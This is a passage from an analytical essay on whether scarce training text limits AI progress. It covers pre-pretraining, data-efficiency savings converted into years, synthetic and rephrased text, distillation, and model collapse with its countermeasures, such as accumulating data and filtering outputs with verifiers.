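Another approach, called pre-pretraining, trains a model on artificial sequences before it sees any language. A program can generate these sequences without limit. Some are strings of nested brackets, in which every opening bracket has a matching closing one later. Others record the states of a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change according to the same rule. Researchers hope that keeping track of brackets or working out hidden rules builds abilities that make language easier to learn.

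In *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) found that with a fixed computing budget and only 100 million tokens of natural language, moving any part of the budget to artificial sequences raised the loss. Repeating the real text worked better. The results were no more favourable to artificial sequences when the supply of text was much larger and they trained an 881-million-parameter model on 50 billion tokens.

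Stern and colleagues traced one of the gains reported in earlier studies to a weak baseline, much as Xu and colleagues had done with diffusion models. They first reproduced the benefit of training on cellular automata, a 5.4 per cent improvement in perplexity (the exponential of the loss). Then they changed the scale of some of the network's random starting weights. This improved the model without pre-pretraining by 9 per cent, and the difference between the two methods disappeared.

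The one exception was when pre-pretraining used extra computing instead of taking it from training on real text. It then helped models trained on 50 or 100 million tokens of language, about as much as a person may learn from, but the benefit was gone by a billion tokens. The models also forgot the artificial sequences soon after they moved on to language. Mixing the sequences in throughout training prevented this but did not significantly improve language prediction.

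### Savings measured in years

A data saving delays a shortage by the time it takes demand to grow by the same factor. Kim and colleagues put the growth of pretraining compute at fourfold a year. Compute-optimal data grows with the square root of compute, so demand doubles every year, and a saving by a factor of S lasts log₂ S years:

| Method | Data saving | Years | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
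| Four passes over the text | 3.7 | 1.9 | One pass |
| Single model with strong weight decay, at its limit | 2.29 | 1.2 | Tuned repetition |
| Five-model ensemble, as trained | 3.75 | 1.9 | Tuned repetition |
| Combined recipe, at its limit | 5.17 | 2.4 | Tuned repetition |
| Hidden tokens | 1.3 | 0.4 | Single model with strong weight decay |
| q0 | 12.9 | 3.7 | Slowrun reference recipe |

Epoch AI's median date of 2028 already accounts for training on the text a few times, so only savings beyond repetition can postpone it. The combined recipe would delay it by 2.4 years, to about the middle of 2030, or by 2.0 years if compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates. Better training alone could postpone a shortage indefinitely only if data efficiency doubled every year for as long as compute kept growing at its present rate.

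These conversions also assume that developers have enough computing power to use the methods. A compute-optimal model for 200 million tokens has about 10 million parameters. The five-model ensemble has 7 billion in total, and at the settings Kim and colleagues recommend, each member makes about 16 passes over the text. Training the ensemble therefore takes roughly 11,000 times as much computing as training the compute-optimal model for one pass.

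If the ensemble were scaled up in proportion to 100 trillion tokens of distinct text, it would have five members of 700 trillion parameters each and take about 3 × 10^31 operations to train, more than 600 times the largest run expected in 2028. At fourfold growth a year, developers would have to wait nearly five years for that much compute, and the text saved would cover 1.9 years of growth in demand. Smaller ensembles would provide part of the benefit sooner, and methods like q0 are reducing the compute needed to train ensembles. Still, this suggests that progress in pretraining would slow once text ran short, instead of continuing at full speed for two more years and then stopping.

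### From millions of tokens to trillions

The largest dataset that Kim and colleagues used for pretraining from scratch had 1.6 billion tokens, about one sixty-thousandth of the distinct usable text on the web. But they have a reason to expect the saving to persist at larger scales. They fitted a curve of the form L = E + A/D^α to each recipe, and the exponents α were all between 0.23 and 0.24 and the floors E between 1.89 and 1.96. If two recipes share the same floor and exponent, one needs a constant multiple of the other's data at every scale.

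But small experiments say little about where the floor is. Xu and colleagues proposed a different law, in which the effects of model size and data are intertwined:

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

Unlike the Chinchilla law, this law reflects that a shortage of text hurts larger models more, because a small model could not have made use of more text. The constant ρ sets how sharp the change is between being limited by model size and being limited by data. When fitted to smaller datasets, the law predicted losses at 400 million tokens with a typical error of 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the Chinchilla law. It also fitted the results of Kim and colleagues much better.

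The law's loss floor, however, is 0.306. For a single model of unlimited size trained with strong weight decay on 200 million tokens, the law gives a loss of 3.06, fairly close to Kim and colleagues' 3.43. At 100 trillion tokens it gives 0.84, whereas their curve gives about 2. A loss of 0.84 is equivalent to choosing among two or three equally likely tokens, and a loss of 2 to choosing among about seven. Both curves fit the small experiments well, but at least one must be wrong about large ones.

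The gains may also be smaller in a frontier run, because strong weight decay and hidden tokens work by preventing overfitting, which is worst when a model is very large for its dataset. In the experiments with hidden tokens, the benefit was 0.03 for a model with 14 parameters per token of unique text, but only 0.006 for one with 0.7. A compute-optimal model has 0.05 parameters per token. These methods would become more useful to frontier developers only as their models outgrew the supply of text.

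The savings may matter sooner in specialised fields, where text is already scarce. Kim and colleagues further trained Meta's pretrained Llama 3.2 3B on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. With smaller batches, repeated passes and an ensemble of eight models, they averaged 40.6 per cent on three mathematics tests. The ordinary method reached 39.2 per cent with the full dataset of 73 billion tokens. The team counts this as a 17.5-fold saving in data, but part of it comes from better training settings, which they did not apply to the run on the full dataset.

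Some improvements from small contests do carry over to large models. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, points to the NanoGPT speedrun, a related contest to reach a set loss in the least time. Muon, a training algorithm from that contest, was later used to train GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. Muon saves computing more than data, so it is only indirect evidence that data-saving methods will carry over too. By April 2026, AI agents had also been credited with four recent contributions to the contest. AI systems can already run small training experiments, but confirming that a data-saving method holds at trillions of tokens still takes a very large training run.

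## Training on text written by models

A language model can write far more text than people can, and developers already train new models partly on this synthetic text. If synthetic text could fully replace human writing, the objection's fourth premise would be false. Synthetic text helps in many experiments, but most of the gains come from rewriting human text or from copying what a stronger model has learned.

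### Ways to make synthetic text

The most common method is rephrasing, in which a model rewrites a web page in another style but keeps its content. *Rephrasing the Web* (2024) proposed this as a way to improve web data. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model rewrite pages either as clear, Wikipedia-style prose or as questions and answers. *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot AI's report on its model of that name, describes a version for long documents, in which a model rewrites each document piece by piece and the developers check the result against the original for changes in meaning.

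To generate textbook chapters, Kang's team gave the model only keywords and outlines taken from web pages. The chapters were about 450 tokens long and often included exercises. Most of the facts in such a chapter have to come from what the model learned in its own training, so its mistakes go into the new training data too.

Developers can also expand a small source into many documents. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a dataset that the AI company PleIAs built mainly from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. One model writes questions about each passage, varying their type, difficulty, language and imagined reader. Another uses the question, the passage and a closely related passage to write out its reasoning and an answer. A fifth of the questions call for a refusal, a correction or a hedged answer, because a model trained only on confident answers learns to answer everything. This process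 turned about 80 million tokens of source text into almost 80 billion tokens of training text.

In distillation, a weaker model learns from a stronger model's answers to questions or tasks, often with the stronger model's reasoning included. Distillation overlaps with other methods of training on model-written text. For example, the two models that generated SYNTH had learned from a frontier model's examples. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a Korean model trained on 8.2 trillion tokens, reports that the model's developers made new synthetic data with stronger open-source models as well as their own.

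### Mixtures and purely synthetic text

Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. Training only on rephrased text was no faster than training on ordinary web pages, and training only on textbook-style text was clearly worse. But with large data budgets, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster. The best share of rephrased text settled at around 30 per cent, while the best share of textbook-style text was often below 5 per cent in small runs. *Rephrasing natural text data with different languages and quality levels* (2024) had found that models trained only on rephrased pages scored 1.8 to 5.5 percentage points lower than a model trained on the originals.

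The fivefold to tenfold gain needs some discounting because Kang's team compared the mixtures with unfiltered web text. Frontier developers filter their web text heavily, which already removes much of the bad writing that rephrasing fixes. The team also extrapolated its results to larger models trained on 50 billion tokens, and predicted that purely rephrased text would do worse than web text and that adding synthetic textbooks would help less.

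Other experiments used different baselines. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from the data-curation company DatologyAI, tested rephrasing text in many styles. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model write extra training text for a copy of itself. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on up to 32 rephrasings of each document.

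| Experiment | Parameters | Training tokens | Synthetic share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 1 billion | up to 200 billion | 33% | Reached the loss of web text 5 to 10 times faster |
| *BeyondWeb* | 8 billion | 180 billion | 40% | 63.7% on 14 tests, against 56.6% for web text |
| Yang and colleagues, smaller run | 3 billion | 200 billion | 37.5% | 50.0% on six tests, against 47.7% for repetition |
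| Yang and colleagues, larger run | 3 billion | 1 trillion | 12.5% | 56.2% on six tests, against 55.4% for repetition |
| Kim and colleagues | 300 million | 200 million real tokens, repeated | 75–90% | Equivalent to 1.5 to 1.8 times as much real text |
| *It's All Training* | 600 million | about 155 billion | 100% | 16 to 17 points above web text on multiple-choice tests |

SYNTH, in the last row, consists largely of questions and answers, which is also the form of the tests. This may explain why its result seems to contradict the finding that purely synthetic text does no better than web text. The models it beat were trained on either about 17 passes through Wikipedia or about one pass through a set of educational PDFs. Even after brief training in answering questions, they scored no better than chance on MMLU, a broad exam. PleIAs did not report results for a mixture of SYNTH and web text,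 which might have done better still.

Some of the gain reported in *BeyondWeb* may come from page selection rather than rephrasing, because DatologyAI rephrased only pages it had selected for quality, while the web baseline had little filtering. A smaller experiment in the same paper isolates the effect of rephrasing. Billion-parameter models trained twice on 10 billion tokens of good web text averaged 45.5 per cent, while models trained once on the same text and once on a rephrased version averaged 49.2 per cent.

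### What rephrasing contributes

Synthetic text helps partly because it is denser. *BeyondWeb* compared Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks, blog posts and stories written by a fairly large model, with plain summaries of web pages written by a smaller one. Models trained on either scored about 47 per cent. A summary contains more facts per token than a rambling web page, and that apparently matters about as much as having a better model write the text.

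Varying the rephrased text also helps. Moonshot AI tested an early version of Kimi K2 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model answered 23.8 per cent correctly after ten passes over the original text, 27.4 per cent after ten passes over one rephrased version, and 28.9 per cent after one pass over each of ten rephrased versions. In the data for the final model, however, Moonshot rephrased each collection at most twice. *Kimi K2* lists factual errors and the difficulty of extending the method to other subjects as open problems.

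A stronger model does not reliably write better training text. Kang and colleagues found that a model with 8 billion parameters produced more useful rephrasings than one with 3 billion, but that one with 70 billion was no better and sometimes worse. In *BeyondWeb*, increasing the rephrasing model from 3 to 8 billion parameters added only 0.4 points to the trained model's score. Among four rephrasing models from different families, the one with the lowest test scores produced the best training text.

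This means rephrasing takes little compute, but it also limits how much rephrasing can contribute to recursive improvement. A feedback loop works only if better models produce better training data, and in these experiments the rephrasing stopped improving once the model doing it reached a size far below that of frontier models.

### The information argument

Kim and colleagues discuss a common argument that synthetic text cannot help at all if its author learned from the same data as the student. It rests on a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let X be whatever the data are evidence about, such as the world or the way people write. Let Y be the dataset and Z the text that a model produces from Y alone. Then

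I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In this sense, a model's output, Z, cannot contain more information about X than its input, Y. Randomness in the writing doesn't help, because random numbers carry no information about X. Keeping the original text doesn't help either, because Y and Z together contain exactly as much information about X as Y alone.

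The theorem is correct, but it assumes that Z comes only from Y. Kim and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to rephrase 200 million tokens of web text. That model had been trained on trillions of tokens, so some of its wider knowledge could reach the student. *BeyondWeb* has the same weakness in its test of whether synthetic text can overcome a shortage. Replacing half of a 20-billion-token dataset with a model's continuations gave the same score as the full dataset, but the model that wrote them had been trained on far more than 20 billion tokens.

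The theorem also counts as information everything that a learner with unlimited computing power could work out from the data. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a different measure, epiplexity, for the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract. By this measure, computation can create information and the order of the data can matter, neither of which is possible in classical information theory.

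A theorem from algebra illustrates the difference. The axioms for a group, a set with a rule for combining its elements, require an identity, which is an element that leaves every other element unchanged when combined with it. That there is only one identity isn't an axiom, but it follows from the axioms. If e and f are both identities, then e combined with f equals f, because e is an identity, and it also equals e, because f is an identity. So e and f are the same. The theorem adds no information to the axioms in the classical sense, but a student who has read only the axioms may not know that the identity is unique.

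Writing down the result of a long derivation can save a great deal of work. The rules of arithmetic determine whether 2^67 − 1 is prime, but for more than two centuries mathematicians had no proof that it isn't, and nobody published its factors until 1903. Anyone who has the factors can check them by multiplying. Similarly, a model that uses a lot of computing power to find a proof can write it down in a few hundred tokens for a later model to learn.

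Yang and colleagues point out that a model trained on "A is B" often does not learn "B is A", so adding the reversed statement to the training text helps. They see their method as compensating for a similar weakness, since ordinary training treats each document separately and misses much of what related documents have in common. On that account, synthetic text partly makes up for an inefficient learning algorithm, and a better algorithm would learn the same things directly from the original text.

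None of this can recover facts that the data neither contain nor imply. If nobody measured the temperature in a village on some day in 1750, a model may be able to estimate it from the season and the weather nearby, but writing a thousand essays about the village won't make the estimate more certain. The models trained on SYNTH, for example, did much worse than a comparable model on tests of broad web knowledge, which the Wikipedia articles did not cover.

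AI research is unusual because its experiments are computations. The code and data of a training run largely determine how well the resulting model will perform, but nobody knows the result until a computer has carried out the run. An AI system doing AI research could therefore use computing power to produce new knowledge about its own field, whereas a chemist also needs a laboratory. The system would still have to run the experiments, because a plausible account of an experiment that never took place is only a guess.

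### Passing on skill and raising it

Recursive improvement depends on improving the best existing model, but distillation can make a weak model much better without improving the best one. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that text from a stronger teacher can be up to seven times as effective as real text, but that the student's performance soon converges to the teacher's. A company that is behind can use distillation to catch up, but the leading company has no stronger model to learn from.

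Distillation can also have a narrow effect. *RePro* (2025) describes training a model to rephrase web pages faithfully. When the training began with examples from OpenAI's GPT-4o, the resulting text helped more with world knowledge but gave a lower overall score. *RePro* suggests that GPT-4o had added its own knowledge to the examples instead of only rewording the pages.

A strong model can be trained without distillation from another company's models. Microsoft AI (2026) trained MAI-Thinking-1, a trillion-parameter model, this way, and it scored 97 per cent on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Its training data may still have included synthetic text from Microsoft's own models.

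The experiment by Yang and colleagues is a better test of whether a model can improve on itself. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on a fixed set of documents. They then found pairs of documents on related subjects and trained the model to write the second after reading the first. For example, it wrote an essay about espresso machines after reading a forum thread about coffee houses in San Diego. Finally, they trained a new model of the same size on both the original documents and the ones the first model had written.

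Their explanation of why this should work is that related documents share an underlying concept, c. The probability of a second document d₂, given the first document d₁, is then

P(d₂ | d₁) = Σ P(d₂ | c) × P(c | d₁)

where the sum runs over possible concepts. To predict d₂ well, the model has to work out from d₁ what the two have in common, which ordinary pretraining does not directly require. The synthetic documents then pass this on to the new model.

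With 10 billion tokens of real text, the method achieved 42 per cent of the gain in test accuracy that came from using 200 billion different tokens. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the amount of text, this is equivalent to having 20^0.42, or about 3.5, times as much text. In the larger run, the method achieved nearly half of the gain that came from increasing the number of different tokens from 50 billion to 482 billion, which is equivalent to having about 3 times as much text. If demand doubles every year, as in the previous section, increases of this size would cover 1.6 to 1.8 years of growth in demand.

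The larger run's result is less favourable when measured by perplexity. On one collection of web text, the method achieved only about a sixth of the available improvement, equivalent to 1.5 times as much text, or about half a year. Fact-checking software also found verifiable mistakes in 15.1 per cent of the synthetic documents in the smaller run and 8.7 per cent in the larger, compared with 1.8 per cent of real documents. The lower error rate in the larger run is encouraging, but a model that learns from its own unverified text will also learn some of its mistakes.

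Kim and colleagues used a more demanding baseline, tuning the number of passes and the weight decay for repeated text. Training on 32 separate rephrasings of each document was equivalent to having 1.48 times as much real text, and the gain had nearly levelled off by that number. Joining all the rephrasings to the original in one very long document raised the figure to 1.64. Splitting the original and inserting a model's explanation of how each part leads to the next raised it to 1.80. These gains correspond to seven to ten months of growth in demand for training text. They also add to the benefit of averaging several models, which suggests that models learn different things from the text through the two methods.

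Llama's greater knowledge may explain some of this gain, but Kim and colleagues give reasons to think it doesn't explain all of it. A student model five times as large gained more from the same synthetic text, although one would expect a more capable student to have less to learn from a fixed teacher. They also cite an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B improved at a factual task by training on its own rephrasings.

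Generating the text would take far less computation than training a large model on it. Producing 32 rephrasings of each document turned 200 million tokens into about 3.7 billion. At the same ratio, 100 trillion tokens of distinct web text would yield about 1,900 trillion. At two operations per parameter for each token, an 8-billion-parameter model would need about 3 × 10^25 operations to generate them, or 6 per cent of the computation used to train Grok 4.

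Synthetic text may matter most to recursive improvement when AI systems invent something that no human has written about. Davidson's essay for Forethought notes that current models learned about the transformer, the standard design for language models, from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs, and that the next model would learn much less about a new technique from one added paper. AI systems would have to write a similarly broad collection themselves. SYNTH shows that a pipeline can expand a source a thousandfold, but it started from well-established encyclopedia articles and drew on a stronger model. A new technique at the frontier would have neither, so the systems would have to run code and check the results to get the examples right.

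## Model collapse and what it implies for repeated self-training

Most of the experiments with synthetic text stop after one round, in which one model generates text and another is trained on it and tested. Recursive improvement would take many rounds, with each model trained partly on its predecessors' output. This can make the models' output steadily less accurate and less varied, an effect researchers call model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024), published in *Nature*, formally defined the effect and made it widely known.

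Some researchers see model collapse as a barrier to recursive improvement. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* describes it as a bottleneck separate from models' difficulty judging their own work. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, call it inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and nearly impossible to reverse. Whether this applies to a self-improving AI depends on whether it keeps the old data and whether anything checks the new data.

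### A worked case

Suppose the real data follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with variance σ². The model is also a Gaussian, and we train it by setting its mean and variance to those of n samples from the real data. We then discard those samples, draw n new ones from the model, and fit again.

Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true mean, so the fitted variance is on average a little too small. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, give the factor for one round as (n − 1)/n. The shortfall compounds, so after t rounds

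expected variance = σ² × (1 − 1/n)^t

With 100 samples per round, an average of 99 per cent of the variance remains after each round, and about 37 per cent remains after 100 rounds. The centre of the curve also drifts, because the sampling errors in the mean accumulate from round to round. The expected squared drift equals the average variance lost, so after 100 rounds the centre is typically about 0.8 of the original standard deviation from where it began.

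The median run also does worse than the average, keeping only about 13 per cent of the original variance. A few lucky runs keep a large variance and pull the average up. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n when measuring the variance removes the bias, so the average variance stays constant. But Shumailov and colleagues proved that even with this correction, the variance of any single run shrinks to zero with probability one. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that single runs are the right thing to look at, since a developer trains one sequence of models and can't average over thousands.

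Larger samples greatly slow the process. With a million samples per round, 100 rounds remove only 0.01 per cent of the expected variance. Increasing the sample size each round can stop it. If the first round has 100 samples and each later round has twice as many as the one before, about 98 per cent of the expected variance remains after any number of rounds, even though all the data after the first round are synthetic. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, proves more generally that simple models of this kind collapse unless the data grow fast enough or the old data stay in use.

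Rare events disappear first. An event with a probability of one in a million has a 37 per cent chance of never appearing among a million samples. If it doesn't appear, a model that simply copies the observed frequencies gives it a probability of zero, and no later generation can bring it back. Shumailov and colleagues call this loss of rare cases early collapse. In late collapse, the model's output has little variety and bears little resemblance to the original data.

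The worked example includes only one of the three sources of error they identify, the finite number of samples. The second is a model too limited to represent the data, such as a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks. The third is imperfect training, which may fail to find the best settings even for a model that could represent the data perfectly. Enough samples would remove the first error but not the other two.

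### The original language-model experiment

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters, on a small collection of Wikipedia articles. This cut its perplexity on unseen articles from 115 to 34. They then split the training text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original, on which they trained the next generation of the model.

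Some of the output became absurd. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model wrote about church architecture, but the model nine generations later listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Penalising repeated phrases did not help and doubled the perplexity.

The measured harm was milder than this example suggests. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that perplexity rose at first, then fell and settled between 12.5 and 50 per cent above that of the first model. In a second version of the experiment, every generation also trained on a random tenth of the original text, and performance fell only slightly. That version used ten passes over the data instead of five, so the original text may not be the only reason the loss was small.

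The way the models generated text probably made the collapse worse. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and picks the most probable. This method leaves out unlikely text before the next round of training begins. A developer who wants varied training data would sample at random instead.

### Replacing and accumulating data

The worked case and the first version of the language-model experiment both discard the original data, whereas on the internet new pages are added to the old ones. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared the two arrangements in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They trained models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a 470-million-token set of simple children's stories. In each round, the latest model wrote a new dataset of the same size, which either replaced the old data or was added to it.

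Replacing the data raised the loss on unseen stories round after round, for every model the team tried. The loss rose faster when they made the models favour more probable words. Accumulating the data left the loss the same or slightly lower. The accumulated datasets were also larger, so the team ran a control in which the data were entirely synthetic but grew at the same rate. Those models still got worse, though more slowly than with replacement. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories, so the benefit depends on keeping a fixed reference in the training set, whoever wrote it.

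Accumulation worked less well for images. In models trained on photographs of faces, the error still rose slowly, and the generated faces still varied in major features such as gender but lost details such as glasses.

Linear regression, which fits a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions to noisy data, shows why the arrangements differ. Suppose each round has n data points, d input variables and noise of variance σ². After the first round, the latest fitted line supplies the outputs for the next set of points, with fresh noise added. After t rounds, the expected squared errors are

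Replacing: σ²d/(n − d − 1) × t

Accumulating: σ²d/(n − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 rounds, the error is 100 times the first model's if each round replaces the data, and 1.63 times if the data accumulates. The data added in round i makes up only 1/i of the total, so the effect of its noise on the line is scaled by 1/i, and its effect on the squared error by 1/i². In the all-synthetic control, the corresponding sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t, which is about 5.2 after 100 rounds and grows very slowly without limit.

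Accumulation has a similar effect on the bell curve. About 98 per cent of the variance survives with 100 samples per round, however many rounds follow, according to a formula that *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) takes from earlier work.

Turgeman and Tirer show that if a bell-curve model accumulates its own samples and never gets new real ones, the squared error of its mean stays within twice that of the first model but never falls to zero. As expected from the information argument in the previous section, accumulation prevents decay but produces no improvement, so a self-improving system needs something more.

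### How much real data is enough

Other researchers reached a much gloomier conclusion about mixtures. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, showed that even 1 per cent of synthetic data can eventually stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. For linear regression with plenty of data, they found

error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

Here p is the synthetic share of the data, and c² measures how much the synthetic answers differ from the true ones. More data shrinks the first term but not the second, so the error levels off at p²c².

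How much this matters depends on the size of the floor. If σ² and c² are both 1 and the synthetic share is 1 per cent, the floor is 0.0001. Ordinary sampling error falls to that level only when there are 10,000 data points for every input variable. With a synthetic share of one half, the floor is 0.25, and sampling error falls to that level with only four data points per variable. At a 1 per cent share, "collapse" therefore means that a model stops improving when it is already very accurate.

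The result also assumes a fixed source of synthetic data with a fixed bias. If each generation learned more about the truth, c² would shrink. Dohmatob and colleagues tested language models by mixing children's stories with imitations written by a GPT-2 model of 124 million parameters. Even moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the improvement that came from more data. They predict that performance will eventually level off. When they trained only on synthetic stories, larger models did better than smaller ones with less than about 10 billion tokens and worse with more than about 30 billion, perhaps because the larger models learned the generator's quirks more thoroughly.

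Turgeman and Tirer studied a training loop that more closely resembles the web, where each new batch mixes real and synthetic samples and nobody knows which are which. For bell-curve models that keep all earlier data, with batches of equal size, they found that the error falls to zero if and only if the sum of r(t)/t over all rounds is infinite, where r(t) is the real share of the batch in round t. Any constant share meets this condition, even 1 per cent. A share that shrinks slowly, such as 1/log t, also meets it, but one that shrinks like 1/√t does not.

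Training that eventually succeeds can still take impractically long. When less than half of each batch is synthetic, the squared error falls in inverse proportion to the number of rounds, as it would with purely real data, so a tenfold reduction takes ten times as many rounds. At 90 per cent synthetic, the error falls only as t^(−0.2), and the same reduction takes 100,000 times as many rounds. According to the Pew detector, AI-written pages still make up less than half of the web, even among recent pages, but new models would learn much more slowly from a mostly synthetic web.

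Fresh data also reduces the effect of errors from earlier rounds. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026) analysed image-style generators trained each round on a share α of fresh data, with the rest coming from the latest model's output. When the errors in each round are small, an error from m rounds ago shrinks to (1 − α)^(2m) of its original size. If every round adds an equal error, the total levels off at about 5.3 times one round's error with 10 per cent fresh data, 1.3 times with 50 per cent, and 1.01 times with 90 per cent, up to constant factors. In their experiment, a ten-dimensional pattern was badly scattered after 20 rounds with 10 per cent fresh data but remained stable with 90 per cent.

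Accumulating data is not guaranteed to prevent collapse in every kind of model. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, proved that it works, even as the share of real data tends to zero, if small changes in a model's parameters make only small changes in its output and each round has enough samples. They also built a model that breaks the first condition. The true data lie between 0 and 1, but the model can also place a little probability between 2 and 3, some of it in an extremely narrow spike. After the first fit, that probability is tiny and the model is excellent. But roughly one time in five, a synthetic sample lands between 2 and 3. The next fit then puts a spike on that point, because this makes the data far more probable under the model, and the model is ruined in its second generation. Barzilai and Shamir call their example artificial and think that neural networks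 mostly meet the first condition, at least approximately.

Models trained on web data also learn from the output of other companies' models. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from each other's output and finds that collapse spreads from unstable sources. In its examples, a model trained entirely on synthetic data does not collapse if the model that produced the data has learned only from stable sources.

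### Disagreement over what counts as collapse

The dispute is partly about how to define model collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers and found eight definitions, including any increase in error, error that grows without limit, shrinking variance, and the loss of rare cases. In one earlier experiment with an image generator, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser's team read the same graph as evidence that collapse had been avoided.

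Schaeffer, who also worked on the accumulation experiments, and his co-authors argue that the catastrophic scenarios assume conditions no developer would choose. Existing web data remains available after each training run, companies keep improving their datasets and filters, and they already hold copies of the web from before chatbots. Schaeffer and his co-authors also calculated how long total collapse would take in a simple mathematical model where each round resamples the data from the round before. The expected number of rounds is proportional to the dataset's size multiplied by its entropy, a measure of its variety. For a dataset of a quadrillion tokens, that comes to trillions of generations of models.

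However, total collapse is a poor indicator of the loss of rare knowledge. Suppose a fact appears ten times in the data in the same resampling model. Each copy produces one copy in the next round on average, but the actual number varies by chance, and the fact is permanently lost once no copies remain. The chance that it survives 100 rounds is less than one in five, regardless of the dataset's size. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves expect models to lose some rare cases under realistic conditions, though they do not know how many or how fast.

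### Filtering the output

All these loops train on whatever the model produces. Developers can instead use a verifier, which is a program, person or model that decides which outputs are good enough to keep. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to calculate the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices, a standard problem in linear algebra. With one attempt per matrix, it came within 1 per cent of the right answer 20.2 per cent of the time. When it produced 50 candidates, the best of them was that accurate 60.4 per cent of the time, but the candidate to which the model gave the highest probability was that accurate only 19.2 per cent of the time. The model's own probabilities were therefore a poor guide to its best answers, and an outside check that picked the best candidate could triple the success rate.

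The check does not have to be perfect. Feng and colleagues analysed questions with two possible answers, where a generator is wrong with probability p. The verifier accepts a correct answer with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. The share of answers that are both correct and accepted is (1 − p)φ, and the share that are wrong and accepted is pψ. The first is larger as long as p is below

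p* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

With unlimited data, a model trained on the accepted answers is always right if the generator's error rate is below this threshold and always wrong if it is above. Without a filter, the threshold is 50 per cent. A verifier that accepts 90 per cent of correct answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones raises it to 75 per cent. If the generator is wrong 70 per cent of the time, this verifier keeps 27 correct answers and 21 wrong ones out of every 100. Real datasets are finite and most questions have more than two possible answers, so the change would be less abrupt.

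In the experiments on eigenvalues and on news summaries, models trained on unfiltered output did worse than the model that generated it, even with more data, but models trained on well-filtered output did better. When Llama 2 wrote the summaries, selecting them with the stronger Llama 3 gave worse results than selecting them with Llama 2 itself.

The gains from repeatedly filtering synthetic data are limited. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) retrained an image model on its own handwritten digits for 40 rounds. The digits became clearer when an outside verifier filtered them, and degenerated otherwise. But their analysis of linear regression shows that the early gains eventually end and the model settles at the verifier's "knowledge center", the answer that the verifier's standard favours. A model that grades essays therefore gradually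 passes on its biases and mistakes, while an exact proof checker has no bias to pass on.

The amount of data also matters. In experiments on mathematical reasoning, *Spend Wisely* (2025) found that performance first improved and then declined if each round used the same amount of filtered data. When the amount increased from round to round, performance rose more steadily, although some models still declined after very long training.

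A verifier that has seen too narrow a range of data can itself cause collapse. Qiao and colleagues studied institutions such as hospitals, which see only their own patients and would reject synthetic cases that don't resemble those patients. They proved that variance shrinks towards zero if each round keeps only the samples closest to a preferred target, even when all earlier data stay in the training set.

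The bell curve shows how strong this effect is. Suppose that each round draws 200 samples, adds the 100 nearest the true centre to the data, and discards nothing from earlier rounds. Ignoring sampling error, about 2 per cent of the variance remains after 100 rounds. Accumulating data without selection keeps about 98 per cent, and even replacing all the data each round keeps 37 per cent on average. The samples that the filter accepts are good, but the variance shrinks because it leaves out those farther from the centre.

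### Comparison with a self-improving AI

The early collapse experiments differ from the way a company would train a series of improving models:

| Feature | Early collapse experiments | Series of improving models |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | Mostly or entirely discarded | Kept, including the web from before chatbots |
| Selection of output | None, or a preference for probable text | Heavy filtering |
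| Outside feedback | None | Tests, proof checkers, experiments and users |
| Aim | Match the original data | Raise a score |

Keeping the old data is easy and prevents the worst outcomes, but it only maintains the model's current abilities. Improvement has to come from feedback. If an AI system runs its programs and experiments and learns from the results, each round can add knowledge, and the theorems about closed loops no longer apply.

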